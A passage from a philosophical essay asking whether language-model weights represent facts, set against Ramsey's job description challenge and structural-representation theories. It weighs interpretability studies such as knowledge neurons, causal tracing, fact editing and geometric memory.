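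Facts may not allow much more structure than that. Ten landmarks and ten questions about each make a hundred facts. Unlike the meaning of "Fa", though, the height of the Eiffel Tower doesn't follow from something general about the tower and something general about heights. Twenty states would be enough only if the state for the tower already included its city, its height and the other eight facts about it. We would then have to ask whether that state has a separate part for each fact.

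A broader factor would cover an entity, so the model would use it for every question about the tower. It would correspond to the speaker's state for the name "a", and damaging it should impair answers about the tower's height and builder as well as its location. Finding such a factor would show that the model keeps track of which thing a question is about, but not that it tacitly knows that the tower is in Paris, since it would use the same factor to give the height. If an edit made the model place the tower in Rome but didn't affect its answers about the height, the edit must have changed something more specific, or only part of the factor for the tower.

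The third kind would cover the consequences of a fact. For example, a tower in Rome would have ticket sellers who speak Italian. Budding cites a case from Meng and colleagues in which a model edited to put the tower in Berlin generated text saying that one passes the Brandenburg Gate on the way there. That answer alone could reflect a simple association between Berlin and its best-known monument, but a wide range of such answers would be harder to explain that way. It would also make the model's state less like the rat's aversion to a food and more like a person's belief that the food is poisonous, because the same information would combine with other information for many purposes.

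The quiz board does as well as a model on paraphrases, since one wire can serve any number of buttons, but it does badly on consequences. Moving the tower's wire from "Paris" to "Rome" won't change which lamp lights for the ticket sellers' language unless the manufacturer has connected those wires too. To get such answers right when nobody had arranged them beforehand, a model would have to combine the tower's new location with whatever else it has about Rome. Ramsey would find it much harder to describe this combining as a wire carrying current, although he could still credit the activations rather than the weights.

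## Do the weights mirror the structure of what they are about?

Ramsey does count inner structures as representations if they work like maps. Morgan discusses one of his examples, a toy car with an S-shaped groove inside. As the car moves forward, a rudder follows the groove and turns the wheel, so the car can drive along an S-shaped road. The groove is a fixed part of the car, much as weights are a fixed part of a trained model, and nobody has to read it. Ramsey counts it as a representation because its shape matches the road and the car steers by that shape. If a model's weights were like the groove, they would pass his own test.

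### What a map has to do

A structural representation has parts whose relations mirror relations in what it represents. Facchin, in *Are generative models structural representations?*, uses a definition of this mirroring that Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie gave in 2004. At least some parts of the vehicle must pair off one-to-one with parts of the target, and some relations among the vehicle's parts must pair off one-to-one with relations among the target's parts. If $m$ is the pairing of parts, and $R_V$ and $R_O$ are paired relations in the vehicle and the target, then

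$$R_V(a,b)\ \Rightarrow\ R_O\big(m(a),m(b)\big)$$

Each dot on a rail map corresponds to a station, and a line between two dots corresponds to track between those stations. The dots don't have to look like stations.

This kind of resemblance is very easy to find. Morgan points out that a New York subway map might also match the connections among some neurons in your brain, which it surely doesn't represent. So the philosopher Paweł Gładziejewski requires more than shared structure. On his account, a structural representation must meet four conditions:

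- It shares structure with its target.
- It guides what the system does about the target, and does so through the shared structure.
- It can do this when the target is absent.
- The system can detect when it is wrong, usually by acting on it and failing.

A traveller's rail map meets all of these conditions. She chooses trains by how the lines on it connect, she can plan the trip at home, and she learns the map is out of date when she gets off at the wrong station.

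### Could a weight matrix be a map?

O'Brien and Opie argued in 2006 that connection weights can represent by resemblance, and supported this by analysing the weights of some simulated networks. As an invented example, suppose a network has one input unit for each city, and each of these connects to the same two units in the next layer. If training sets the two weights leaving each city's unit to the city's east-west and north-south position, the weights form a map. The pair for Paris is closer to the pair for Brussels than to the pair for Rome, even when the network isn't running.

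Gładziejewski made a related case about brains in 2016. According to the theory of predictive processing, a brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects itself when a prediction is wrong. The predictions come from a generative model, a structure that captures how things in the world cause sensory states. Gładziejewski argues that generative models meet all four conditions. They guide action, because on this theory an agent moves by predicting certain bodily signals and then making those predictions come true. They also seem to work offline, in memory and imagination. And they allow the brain to detect errors. If you expect to taste coffee but taste something else, the mismatch shows that your model was wrong.

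He argues for shared structure by treating a generative model as a graph, a set of nodes joined by links. Each node stands for one variable in the environment, and a link joins two nodes only if their variables are related. Facchin objects that a graph is a mathematical object and can't steer anything. The vehicle has to be a concrete thing, like the groove in the toy car, so the resemblance has to be in the machinery itself.

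Facchin argues that superpositional storage prevents an artificial network's weights from mirroring the structure of what they are about, though researchers often say that a network encodes its generative model in its weights. If each weight helps to store many items, weights don't pair off one-to-one with parts of the target. He also explains why we shouldn't drop the one-to-one requirement. Suppose a single dot on a rail map stood for both Lyon and Marseille. A line from Paris to that dot would be accurate if Paris had a link to either city, so the map wouldn't show which city Paris was linked to. He does allow several parts of a vehicle to stand for the same thing.

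Facchin denies only that weights represent by resemblance. He does not deny that they represent relations among things, which a sign can do without resembling anything. For example, we could stipulate that "§" stands for an age difference between two people. His denial still matters for the dispute with Ramsey, because anyone who claims that weights represent but gives up resemblance needs another answer to the job description challenge.

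The superposition argument works best if the parts of the vehicle are individual weights, but O'Brien and Opie's definition doesn't say what the parts have to be. When two key-value pairs share every weight in a small matrix, anyone who knows the keys can still recover each value. Facchin says that shared structure lets us tell which part stands for what once we know the mapping rule, and the keys could be part of that rule. He might answer that these "parts" are only our way of dividing up the matrix. The problem doesn't arise in the cities example, where each pair of weights belongs to one city, so whether weights can form a map may depend on which weights we mean.

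### A network that learned a rail map

In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues trained networks to memorise graphs. Their main graph is like a rail system in which many lines of equal length leave a central station and never meet again. Each station has its own token. In some training examples, the input was a station and the correct output was a neighbouring one. For the large graphs, these examples covered every link in both directions. In other examples, the input was a terminus and the correct output was the route to it from the centre. The researchers used some of the lines for these route examples and kept the rest for testing.

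Naming the first stop is the hard part because it requires choosing the right line. In the strictest version, the researchers trained the network to name only the first stop, using 75% of the lines. It had seen every link in the remaining lines, but never a terminus together with the first stop on its line. Working back from the terminus takes up to ten steps, and the network had to answer without writing any of them down. Transformers and Mamba networks, which have a different design, named the right first stop for unseen lines with up to 100% accuracy, on graphs of as many as 50,000 stations. But when the whole graph is in the prompt instead of the weights, networks trained to predict the next token fail at this task even on tiny graphs.

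This is surprising if the network stores each link as a separate association. In that case, the score it gives to station $v$ after station $u$ would be

$$f(u)[v]=\Phi(u)^{\top}W\,\Phi(v)$$

where $\Phi(u)$, the vector for station $u$, is an arbitrary key and the matrix $W$ holds the links. The score is high only for neighbours, so finding the first stop requires repeating the lookup once for every step back. Training would give the network almost no hint until it had the whole sequence of lookups right, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues would expect the difficulty of learning this to grow exponentially with the length of the line.

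In what they call geometric memory, there is no separate table of links, and the score comes from the vectors themselves:

$$f(u)[v]=\Phi(u)\cdot\Phi(v)$$

Suppose all the stations on line A have vectors near $(1,0)$ and all those on line B have vectors near $(0,1)$. The terminus of line A, at $(0.9,0.1)$, then has a score of 0.86 with line A's first stop at $(0.95,0.05)$ and 0.14 with line B's first stop at $(0.05,0.95)$, so one comparison replaces ten lookups.

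The researchers found this sort of arrangement in the trained networks. The vector for a terminus was more closely aligned with the first stop on its own line than with first stops on other lines. The arrangement also appeared when they trained networks only on neighbouring stations, without any routes.

It may seem odd that examples of single links could teach a network about distant stations. Let $A$ be a matrix with a 1 for each pair of neighbours and a 0 for every other pair. Then $A^{\ell}$ counts the ways of getting from one station to another in $\ell$ steps. If $e_i$ are the eigenvectors of $A$ (directions that multiplication by $A$ only stretches, shrinks or reverses), scaled to length 1, and $\lambda_i$ are the amounts of stretching, then

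$$A^{\ell}=\sum_i \lambda_i^{\ell}\,e_ie_i^{\top}$$

As $\ell$ grows, the terms with the largest $\lambda_i$ dominate. Vectors built mainly from the corresponding directions therefore reflect long-range connections, even though the data contained only single links. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found a bias towards these directions in a much simpler two-layer network. They conjecture that transformers have the same bias, mixed with some ordinary lookup.

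They couldn't explain why the networks learn the geometry instead of lookup. When the vectors are frozen, the same small architectures can fit the same links by lookup alone. Lookup is also much quicker to learn, taking two training steps on tiny graphs where the geometry took about a hundred. The geometry isn't a much shorter description of the data either.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained small and mid-sized networks from scratch on artificial graphs, and they warn that extending their findings to natural language is far from straightforward. They also cite another group whose models, on graphs of fewer than 500 nodes, could infer only routes or parts of routes they had already seen. They suspect this was because that group trained its models on routes but not on separate links. Results for two-step questions in ordinary language have also been mixed. The experiment by Noroozizadeh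 and colleagues shows that gradient descent can turn isolated facts into something like a map, but not that it does so with facts about landmarks.

### Is the map in the weights or in the activations?

In these experiments the geometry is in the token embeddings, the first vectors the network looks up. Each embedding is an activation, but it is copied from a row of a trained table that is part of the weights. If we picture an input unit for each token, as in the example of the cities, the row holds the weights from that unit to the first layer. Looking up a row is an exception to the rule that a network doesn't look up its weights.

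The embedding table seems to escape both of Facchin's objections to networks. Its rows correspond one-to-one with the stations. His other objection concerns activation space, which consists of all the activation patterns a layer could produce. Paul Churchland held that the arrangement of patterns in this space resembles what the network has learned about. Facchin replies that the space is abstract and that only individual patterns ever occur in the network. But the rows of an embedding table all exist at once in the computer's memory.

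This doesn't carry over easily to the Eiffel Tower. Ministral-3-8B has no single token for the tower, so its embedding table has no row for it, and a vector for the tower appears only in later layers. Noroozizadeh and colleagues allow that a geometry could be in a later layer and would still call it geometric memory. But the weights might then contain no map of landmarks and only dispose the model to produce suitably arranged vectors when prompts mention landmarks.

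Morgan expects Ramsey to reply that the relations among a network's activation patterns are merely latent dispositions. He answers that a working model doesn't need to look like its target. Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers, looked nothing like a tide but worked like one in the ways that mattered. By that standard, weights could count as a model because of the vectors they produce and how those vectors relate to each other.

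If correct outputs were enough to make a device a model, nearly any device that produced them would count, including a quiz board whose wire produces "Paris" for the right questions. The tide predictor has moving parts whose interactions correspond to something in the tides. Comparing the weights to it would help only if researchers found a similar correspondence in how the weights produce their vectors.

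### How the rail network does on the four conditions

The embedding table and ordinary lookup both share structure with the graph. In the simplest form of lookup, $W$ is a rotated copy of the matrix $A$, so it mirrors which stations are neighbours. The embedding table's geometry adds a usable relation between stations that never appeared together in training.

The evidence that this relation guides the answers is fairly good. The network gets the first stop right on lines where it could not have memorised the answer. Networks with frozen vectors, which kept any geometry from forming, failed, so the vectors matter for learning the task. A more direct test of the trained network would be to move the row for one terminus in among the stations of another line. If the network then gave the other line's first stop, that would be strong evidence that it was using the arrangement as a map.

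The network also meets the condition of working when its target is absent, since no prompt describes the graph. Facchin argues that this condition is a problem for a different proposal. *Content and misrepresentation in hierarchical generative models*, which builds on Gładziejewski's account, holds, as Facchin reads it, that the whole web of causal links among a brain's activity patterns mirrors the causal structure of the world. Facchin objects that a whole brain is never out of contact with the world. This objection doesn't carry over to network weights, since a file of weights can easily sit on a laptop with no contact with what it is about.

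It is less clear what the weights mirror. The rail network existed only as training examples, and a geometry learned from ordinary text might likewise mirror how people write about cities rather than where the cities are.

The condition about detecting errors is the hardest to meet. The table can be wrong, for instance by placing two unconnected stations close together. During training, a program detects wrong answers and corrects the weights, so the condition is met for that period if we count the program as part of the system. After training, nothing corrects the table, even if the model detects a mistake during a conversation.

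### Would passing the test set weights apart?

Morgan doubts that structural representations differ from the receptors that Ramsey rejects. He thinks the psychologist C. R. Gallistel gives the best account of structural representation. It requires that an inner system match the structure of an outer one, that the outer system establish and maintain the match by influencing the inner one, and that the inner system guide behaviour towards the outer one. A fruit fly's temperature-sensitive neurons meet these requirements, because their activity varies with the temperature and the fly uses them to avoid extreme heat. But they are also receptors in Dretske's sense. A car's oil light matches its target more coarsely than a fuel gauge does, but Morgan sees no reason to say that only the gauge represents.

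Requiring a representation to work when its target is absent doesn't distinguish mental representations from non-mental ones either. The plant *Lavatera cretica* turns its leaves overnight towards the place where the sun will rise, and keeps doing so for several days in darkness. Morgan accepts that the plant's internal clock may be a representation, but not a mental one. Facchin (2021), in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, goes further and concludes that both receptors and structural representations merely pass on causal influence.

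Trained weights don't fit Morgan's argument neatly, though. Gallistel requires the target to keep influencing the representation, which is a large part of why every structural representation turns out to be a receptor. Weights stop changing when training ends. Similarly, the groove in Ramsey's toy car wouldn't change if somebody straightened the road, and neither would a printed map. If we follow Gallistel strictly, none of these is a structural representation. It seems better to relax his requirement than to exclude printed maps, and weights could then be structural representations without being receptors.

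In the rail example, then, there is a reasonable case that some of the weights represent the rail network and don't merely ground dispositions, if we don't require the trained network to detect its own errors. They would represent it in the same undemanding sense as the groove represents the road. It wouldn't follow that the trained network knows the rail network, any more than the toy car knows the road.

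## Where do facts appear when researchers trace them in a language model?

The researchers who trained networks on rail maps knew every link they had put in. Nobody has a list like that for a language model, or knows in advance which of its billions of weights help it answer that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Researchers have therefore mostly started with correct answers and looked for the parts of the model that affect them. They have concentrated on MLP layers, which contain about two thirds of a typical transformer's weights.

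### Keys and values

The usual way of thinking about these layers comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Between its two matrices, an MLP layer has a few thousand units called neurons. Each neuron has a row of weights $k_i$ in the first matrix, called its key, and a column of weights $v_i$ in the second, called its value. The layer's output is

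$$m=\sum_i \sigma(k_i\cdot x)\,v_i$$

where $x$ is the incoming vector and $\sigma$ suppresses negative scores. The first matrix scores how well $x$ matches each key, and the second adds up the values in proportion to those scores. If $x$ scores 3 against one key, 0.5 against another and below zero against all the rest, the layer outputs three times the first value plus half of the second.

The formula only rewrites the two multiplications and holds even for a layer with random weights, so it doesn't show that the layer acts as a memory. Evidence for that has to come from what the keys of a trained model respond to. Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 keys in each layer. They chose 160 keys at random, found the 25 training passages that scored highest against each, and asked graduate students to look for patterns in the passages.

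The students found at least one pattern for every key. In the lower layers, the patterns were mostly superficial. For example, one key responded to passages ending in "substitutes". Keys in the upper layers more often responded to a topic, such as television programmes, or to text that broke off partway through a range of times ("between 3 pm and 7"). The researchers also applied the model's final scoring step to the values to find each value's highest-scoring word. In the upper layers, this word matched the one that followed the passage its key responded to most strongly up to 3.5% of the time, compared with about 0.0004% for random guessing.

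None of the published examples is a fact like the location of the Eiffel Tower. If a key that responds to passages about television has any content, it seems to be about the text. A single key-value pair also rarely determined a layer's top word. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word differed from every value's top word. When a single value did match, the word was usually a very common one, such as "of". These results support the claim that keys and values help cause the model's predictions. They give little reason to think that any one pair represents where the tower is, although many pairs together might.

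### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, searched for the neurons that matter to one particular fact. They used BERT, an older model that fills in blanks, and gave it prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank. For each neuron at the position of the blank, they calculated a score:

$$\text{score}=\bar n\int_0^1\frac{\partial P(\alpha\bar n)}{\partial n}\,d\alpha=P(\bar n)-P(0)$$

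Here $\bar n$ is the neuron's normal activation, and $P(n)$ is the probability of the right answer when the activation is $n$. The integral adds up the effects of raising the activation gradually from zero, so the score is how much probability the right answer would lose if the activation were zero.

A neuron could score highly because it helps with the grammar of one prompt. To exclude such neurons, Dai and colleagues scored neurons on several wordings of each fact and kept only those that scored highly on most of them. They adjusted the cut-off to keep an average of two to five neurons per fact, and the final average was 4.13. The method in effect searches for a common cause of the model's answers to differently worded prompts.

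Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, so a probability of 50% would fall to about 36%. Doubling their activations raised the probability by 31% on average. Making the same changes to neurons chosen only for being highly active made almost no difference.

The drop in probability is unsurprising, since the method selects neurons by how much the answer depends on them. The more interesting result is that about four of the nearly 37,000 neurons in BERT's MLP layers can matter this much across different wordings. Most of the probability remained, so these neurons can't be the only cause of the answer. They also weren't exclusive to one fact, because two facts about the same relation, such as the capitals of two countries, shared 1.23 knowledge neurons on average. Facts about different relations shared almost none.

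Dai and colleagues then tested the neurons on sentences from the web. The neurons for Dublin being Ireland's capital were most active for a sentence about a trip to "Dublin, the capital and largest city of Ireland" and much less active for one that called Dublin perhaps the most iconic destination in Ireland. So they don't respond simply to the presence of both names, but they may respond to the word "capital", which only the first sentence contains.

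This is good evidence that the neurons partly cause the answer and weaker evidence that they represent the fact. Moreover, suppressing or amplifying the neurons changes activations, not weights. In a separate test, the researchers did alter the weights in the neurons' values. They subtracted the vector for the old answer and added a multiple of the vector for a new one. The new answer became BERT's top choice in 34% of cases, and never when they altered randomly chosen neurons instead. The weights in those values clearly affect the answer, but they would also do so if they only made certain words more probable.

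### Restoring the Space Needle

Meng and colleagues looked at every position in a prompt. Their method, causal tracing, runs a model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and predicts "Seattle", while the researchers record all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the first vectors for the subject's name. The model loses information about what the prompt is about and will probably answer wrongly.
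3. In the restoration run, they start from the noisy vectors again, but at one position and one layer they put back the activation from the clean run. The model computes everything after that as usual.

If $o$ is the right answer, the total effect of the noise and the indirect effect of the restored activation are

$$\text{TE}=P_{\text{clean}}(o)-P_{\text{corrupted}}(o),\qquad \text{IE}=P_{\text{restored}}(o)-P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

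The researchers traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, got right. On average, the right answer had a probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run, so the total effect was about 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one activation vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring activations just before the answer also had large effects, as expected, because the model computes its answer directly from them.

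Meng and colleagues also restored only what the MLP layers had added at a position, or only what attention had added. Restoring one layer's contribution at a time made almost no difference, so they restored ten neighbouring layers together. At the subject's last token, MLP contributions from the middle layers recovered up to 6.6 points, while attention recovered only 1.6. The pattern was similar in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion).

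All three runs use the same weights, so causal tracing directly shows only which activations matter. A supporter of Ramsey can accept that without accepting any claim about weights. It is also unclear whether the restored activation represents Seattle or only gives the later layers the identity of the building in the prompt.

In a follow-up experiment, the researchers again restored an activation at the subject's last token, but kept the MLP contributions at that position as they had been in the corrupted run. Restoring activations from the lowest layers then no longer had an effect, while restoring those from higher layers worked almost as well as before. Apparently the MLP layers in between change the vector in a way that the answer depends on. Blocking attention in the same way produced no such change. This is evidence that the weights of the middle MLP layers help to cause the answer,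 since blocking those layers' contributions takes their weights out of the computation at that position. It doesn't show that the weights represent the fact, because a wire behind a quiz board also helps to cause the right answer.

Some traces show how something can cause an answer without representing the fact. When the model predicted where Madame de Montesson had died, the title "Madame" seemed to matter most. The model may only have guessed that someone with a French title died in a French city. Causal tracing finds the causes of an answer whether the model guessed it or remembered it. To tell which it did, researchers would have to ask other questions, such as where an invented Madame died.

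### Editing a layer where the fact isn't

If the middle layers store a fact, they should be the best place to change it. Meng and colleagues reported that this was so on average. When they altered one MLP matrix to give the model a new answer, the change carried over best to other wordings of the prompt if the matrix was in a middle layer. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the layers where tracing locates an individual fact are also the best ones to edit. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and tried editing each one at nine layers.

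Tracing results barely helped predict how well an edit would work. Many facts seemed to be in layers that editing methods don't normally alter, yet editing the usual layers worked for those facts too. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual layer for these edits, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to change.

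The average edit score was above 96% at every layer except the last, which may have left too little variation for the comparison to reveal anything. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in scores on average. Much of the variation was still unexplained, but the tracing results accounted for at most another 3.2 percentage points.

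Their explanation for the mismatch is that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so, while an edit at one layer can override what the model has gathered at others. Similarly, we could make a database program print "Rome" as the Eiffel Tower's location by changing either the tower's row or the code that prints the result. Changing the printing code would work, but it wouldn't show that the code had contained the location. So a successful edit is poor evidence of where a fact was stored. For the same reason, the mismatch doesn't show that facts have no location in the weights.

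The result also weakens Budding's case for tacit knowledge, which relied on the edits by Meng and colleagues. If one edit changes the answers to many paraphrases, the edited model has a common factor behind those answers, but the edit may have created it. The original model could have produced its answers to those paraphrases by several separate routes, all of which the edit overrides.

### Neurons for "these" and "those"

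Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the search for knowledge neurons to grammar. In "Carl cures those horses", the word before "horses" has to be "these" or "those", not "this" or "that". They looked for the neurons in BERT that matter most to this choice. One neuron mattered for both singular words and another for both plural words, and suppressing them changed the probabilities BERT gave to these words. So the procedure that finds a handful of neurons for Ireland's capital also finds a couple for grammatical number.

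Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. They found that changing the activations of knowledge neurons shifted probabilities but had only a limited effect on which answer was most probable. When they edited weights with Meng and colleagues' method, the method did badly on two kinds of consistency test. In one, a model edited to make Rome the capital of Canada should also give Canada as the country whose capital is Rome. In the other, a model edited to give a new answer about who treats toothache should give the same answer about tooth pain.

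The grammar result defeats the argument that if a few neurons are responsible for a fact, they must hold knowledge of it, but it leaves open whether they do. A neuron that helps produce both "these" and "those" is the sort of common factor that Evans and Davies were looking for. Ramsey would presumably say that the neuron just makes plural words more probable, and that calling it a representation of plurality explains nothing more. He could then ask why a neuron that makes "Dublin" more probable should be any different.

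The tests with capitals and synonyms bear more directly on representation. If a system represented a city as Canada's capital, we would expect it to use this whether a question named the city or the country. But these tests concern facts that researchers edited into the model, and a fact the model learned in training might connect with other facts in ways that an edited one doesn't.

Dai and colleagues found facts in BERT's top layers, while Meng and colleagues found them in the middle layers of GPT models. Niu and colleagues also point to this as a conflict, but it may not be one. Dai and colleagues examined only the neurons at the blank, where the model was about to give its answer, so they couldn't have found anything that happened earlier at the subject's name.

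### Weights that few inputs need

Most of the experiments so far started with particular facts and looked for parts of the model that affected them. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, started with the weights. A direction in the weights has high curvature if the model's average prediction error rises steeply when the weights are shifted slightly along it. Many inputs probably depend on such a direction. Shifting the weights along a low-curvature direction makes little difference on average, though it may greatly affect predictions on a few inputs.

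This contrasts with the earlier finding that a model's loss on a single memorised passage is unusually sensitive to changes in the weights. Merullo and colleagues accept that finding, but point out that the sensitive directions differ from passage to passage. Over a large body of text these sensitivities average out, so the directions that serve memorised passages look flat. Directions that help with nearly all passages keep a moderate curvature after averaging.

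To separate the two, the researchers rewrote each MLP matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W=\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}\,q_i\,p_j^{\top},\qquad \text{curvature}_{ij}\approx\lambda_i\mu_j$$

Each $p_j$ is a direction in the layer's input, and $\mu_j$ measures how strongly typical inputs point along it. Each $q_i$ is a direction in the layer's output, and $\lambda_i$ measures how sensitive the penalty is to changes in that direction. Each piece of the matrix maps one input direction to one output direction, much like a single key-value pair, and $C_{ij}$ is the amount of that piece in the matrix. The researchers could then keep the pieces with the highest curvature and delete the rest.

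They tested this on OLMo-2 7B, a model whose training data are public. They counted a passage as memorised if the model reproduced 48 tokens of it when given the preceding 64. At the input to the MLP in layer 22, the lowest-curvature half of the directions were 23% more active on memorised passages than on other text. The highest-curvature tenth were 26% more active on the other text.

Deleting the low-curvature pieces greatly reduced the model's recitation of memorised passages. It also made the model worse at recalling facts and at arithmetic, but not at logical reasoning or at answering factual questions when the prompt contained the answer. The contrast between recalling facts and reading them in the prompt matters most for the dispute about weights. It resembles the contrast between Wei and colleagues' two tasks about Kenya, but here the researchers changed the weights and, of these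 two abilities, impaired only recall. Unlike causal tracing, this shows directly that some weights matter more for recalling facts than for using facts in the prompt.

Another possible explanation is that recall and arithmetic need exact answers, so any loss of precision would harm them more than it would harm reasoning. But Merullo and colleagues found that performance fell most on the tasks that had most strongly activated the deleted pieces, and they conclude that these tasks rely on specialised directions in the weights. If they are right about arithmetic, a language model may be a little more like Dennett's calculator with a stored table of sums than like the one whose circuits just add.

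The results also count against the strongest form of superpositional storage, in which every item uses all the weights equally. But they concern large groups of pieces, and nobody has shown that any single piece is specifically for the Eiffel Tower. The experiment supports the claim that something in the weights causes factual answers, but it leaves open whether the pieces represent anything, since a machine can need a part only for rare jobs without that part representing anything.

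### One neuron for one thing

*MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) still counts earlier work on finding and editing facts as strong evidence that MLP layers are "a locus of factual storage". Work by Hase and colleagues makes successful edits seem weaker evidence for this than they once did. The title of *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) describes a less tidy process. If retrieval is redundant, a model can have several causes that are each sufficient to produce the same answer, so disabling one in an experiment may have little effect.

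There is also some doubt about whether neurons are the right units to look at. A model's features may be directions that involve many neurons at once, in which case the key and value of one neuron needn't correspond to anything we can name. According to *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026), the weights would still encode associations, but between directions. In its idealised example, an MLP layer first combines features at the word "Jordan" into one for the basketball player, and this then activates features such as "plays basketball". On the other hand, as its title says, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) defends the original units. (Sparse autoencoders are separate networks that researchers train to find features in a model's activations.)

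*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports evidence that language models have neurons resembling the hypothesized "grandmother cell", a brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother. The researchers gave models many prompts about the same person or thing and looked for MLP neurons that responded consistently. They found candidates, which they call entity cells, in the early layers of seven models from five families. In Qwen2.5-7B, suppressing an entity's cells made the model lose facts about that entity in particular, and activating just one cell often steered the model towards facts about it. The effects were weaker and less consistent in the other models.

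An entity cell is a common factor for an entity, not for any one fact about it. But it has a better claim to represent the entity than a knowledge neuron has to represent a fact. In one test, the researchers replaced the entity's name in the prompt with a placeholder and activated the cell artificially. This could restore the model's access to facts about the entity, whereas activating the wrong cell worked less well. The rest of the model apparently responds to the cell's activity much as it would to a mention of the entity. The cell therefore seems to be used as a stand-in for the entity, as Ramsey requires. This use can also go wrong, because the cell could be active when the prompt is about something else.

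Even so, a temporary activation stands in for the entity. The cell's key persists, but it may only make the cell respond to the right name. And because the same cell is used for every question about a given building, the remaining steps from identifying the building to outputting "Seattle" must depend on other weights.

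## Is a fact retrieved from the weights or reconstructed each time?

Once a model has identified the building in a prompt, it still has to produce the name of a city. A database does this by retrieval, finding a stored item and copying it out. Reconstruction computes the answer afresh from partial contributions, as a person might work out what she ate on some Tuesday last month from what she usually eats, where she was that day and a vague memory of soup.

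If models retrieve facts, the stored items are obvious candidates for representations. If they reconstruct facts, there may be no such items, and Ramsey's view that the weights only dispose the model to answer becomes more tempting.

### How the two should fail

Retrieval and reconstruction should lead to different mistakes. When a database goes wrong, it returns nothing or the wrong row, but never a mixture of two rows. A system that reconstructs should sometimes produce blends. Its errors should also tend to be plausible, because whatever favours the right answer will often favour similar answers too. In a language model, a blend would show up in the scores for possible next tokens rather than in the answer itself, because the model outputs one token at a time. Similar answers would score close behind the right one, as Lyon might behind Paris.

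McClelland and Rumelhart (1985), in *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information*, built small networks that reconstruct patterns from fragments. In one simulation, 16 units coded a dog's appearance and eight coded its name. The network was trained on 50 dogs, each with its own name and each a random distortion of one typical dog. It came to respond more strongly to the typical dog than to any distorted version and could complete the typical dog from a fragment, but it learned no name for the typical dog. Another network, trained on dogs, cats and bagels, produced the right appearance for each name, but when given a fragment that fitted both the dog and the cat, it produced a blend of the two.

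Blends don't prove that memories share the same weights, however. Some rival theories held that the mind stores every experience separately and combines many of them when it needs an answer. Someone who kept fifty photographs of dogs in a drawer and laid them on top of each other whenever asked for a typical dog would also produce a blend. McClelland and Rumelhart recognised this, and thought the theories differ over whether the combining happens during storage or later. They favoured combining during storage, partly because separate traces seemed to require unlimited space and some way of searching it.

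Clean answers don't prove separate storage either, since the network with the dogs, cats and bagels stored all three in one set of weights. A blended answer is evidence that several things contributed to it, but not of how the system stores them.

### Can a shared trace be about one thing?

Philosophers of memory have debated a similar question. *Simulationism and Memory Traces* describes a common view among them that memory's main function is to reproduce a past event by retrieving content preserved in a memory trace. The standard version is the causal theory that C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher proposed in 1966. Robins (2016), in *Representing the past*, explains why the theory needs traces. Suppose a woman reads her old journals and starts to think about events that hadn't crossed her mind for decades. She is remembering if the journals merely prompt her, but relearning if they supply information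 she had lost. According to the causal theory, she remembers only if her present thought depends on a trace, which is a state that the original event left in her and that she has kept ever since.

Robins argues that distributed traces can't provide the history connecting a memory to a particular event. On the account she criticises, remembering a party means activating a pattern of links between features such as "party", "cake" and "balloons". Every later party changes some of the same links, so the effect of any one party gradually fades. Someone who recalls the cake at her seventh birthday may be relying on what parties are usually like. In *Propping up the Causal Theory*, Langland-Hassan reports critics' similar objection that many experiences can shape a single trace, which seems to prevent it from linking a memory to any one of them.

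Sutton and O'Brien (2022), in *Distributed traces and the causal theory of constructive memory*, argue that a distributed trace can have content, and that this is compatible with a causal theory. They drop the requirement that each trace belong to a single event. The philosopher Markus Werning ties each trace to one event but denies that it represents anything. So whether a trace has content is a separate question from whether it belongs to one event, and Robins's objection is about the second.

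Her argument also doesn't apply directly to a network's weights. She points out that every node in the traces she discusses has a fixed meaning, whereas a single unit in a connectionist network need not mean anything. History also matters less for facts than for events. You can know that Paris is the capital of France without retaining a trace of any particular lesson, and a model presumably learns where the Eiffel Tower is from many passages. History might matter if a model output somebody's home address and we wanted to know whether the address came from one leaked document or was a good guess based on other texts.

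For most facts, then, the only question is whether a state shaped by many passages can have the content of one fact. McClelland and Rumelhart described a trace as a set of changes to the weights, which is not a copy of the original pattern but "something from which a replica of that pattern can be recreated". On this description, the changes could have content without being copies, though it doesn't show that they do.

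### From the subject to the answer

Researchers can look for reconstruction in language models by following a single answer through the layers. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) did this with about 1,200 prompts each for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the models correctly continue with "Apple". It found three steps in how the models produce the answer.

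1. Early MLP layers add information about the subject to the vector at the last token of its name.
2. Information about the relation, in this case ownership, reaches the last position in the prompt.
3. Attention at the last position extracts the answer from the subject's vector.

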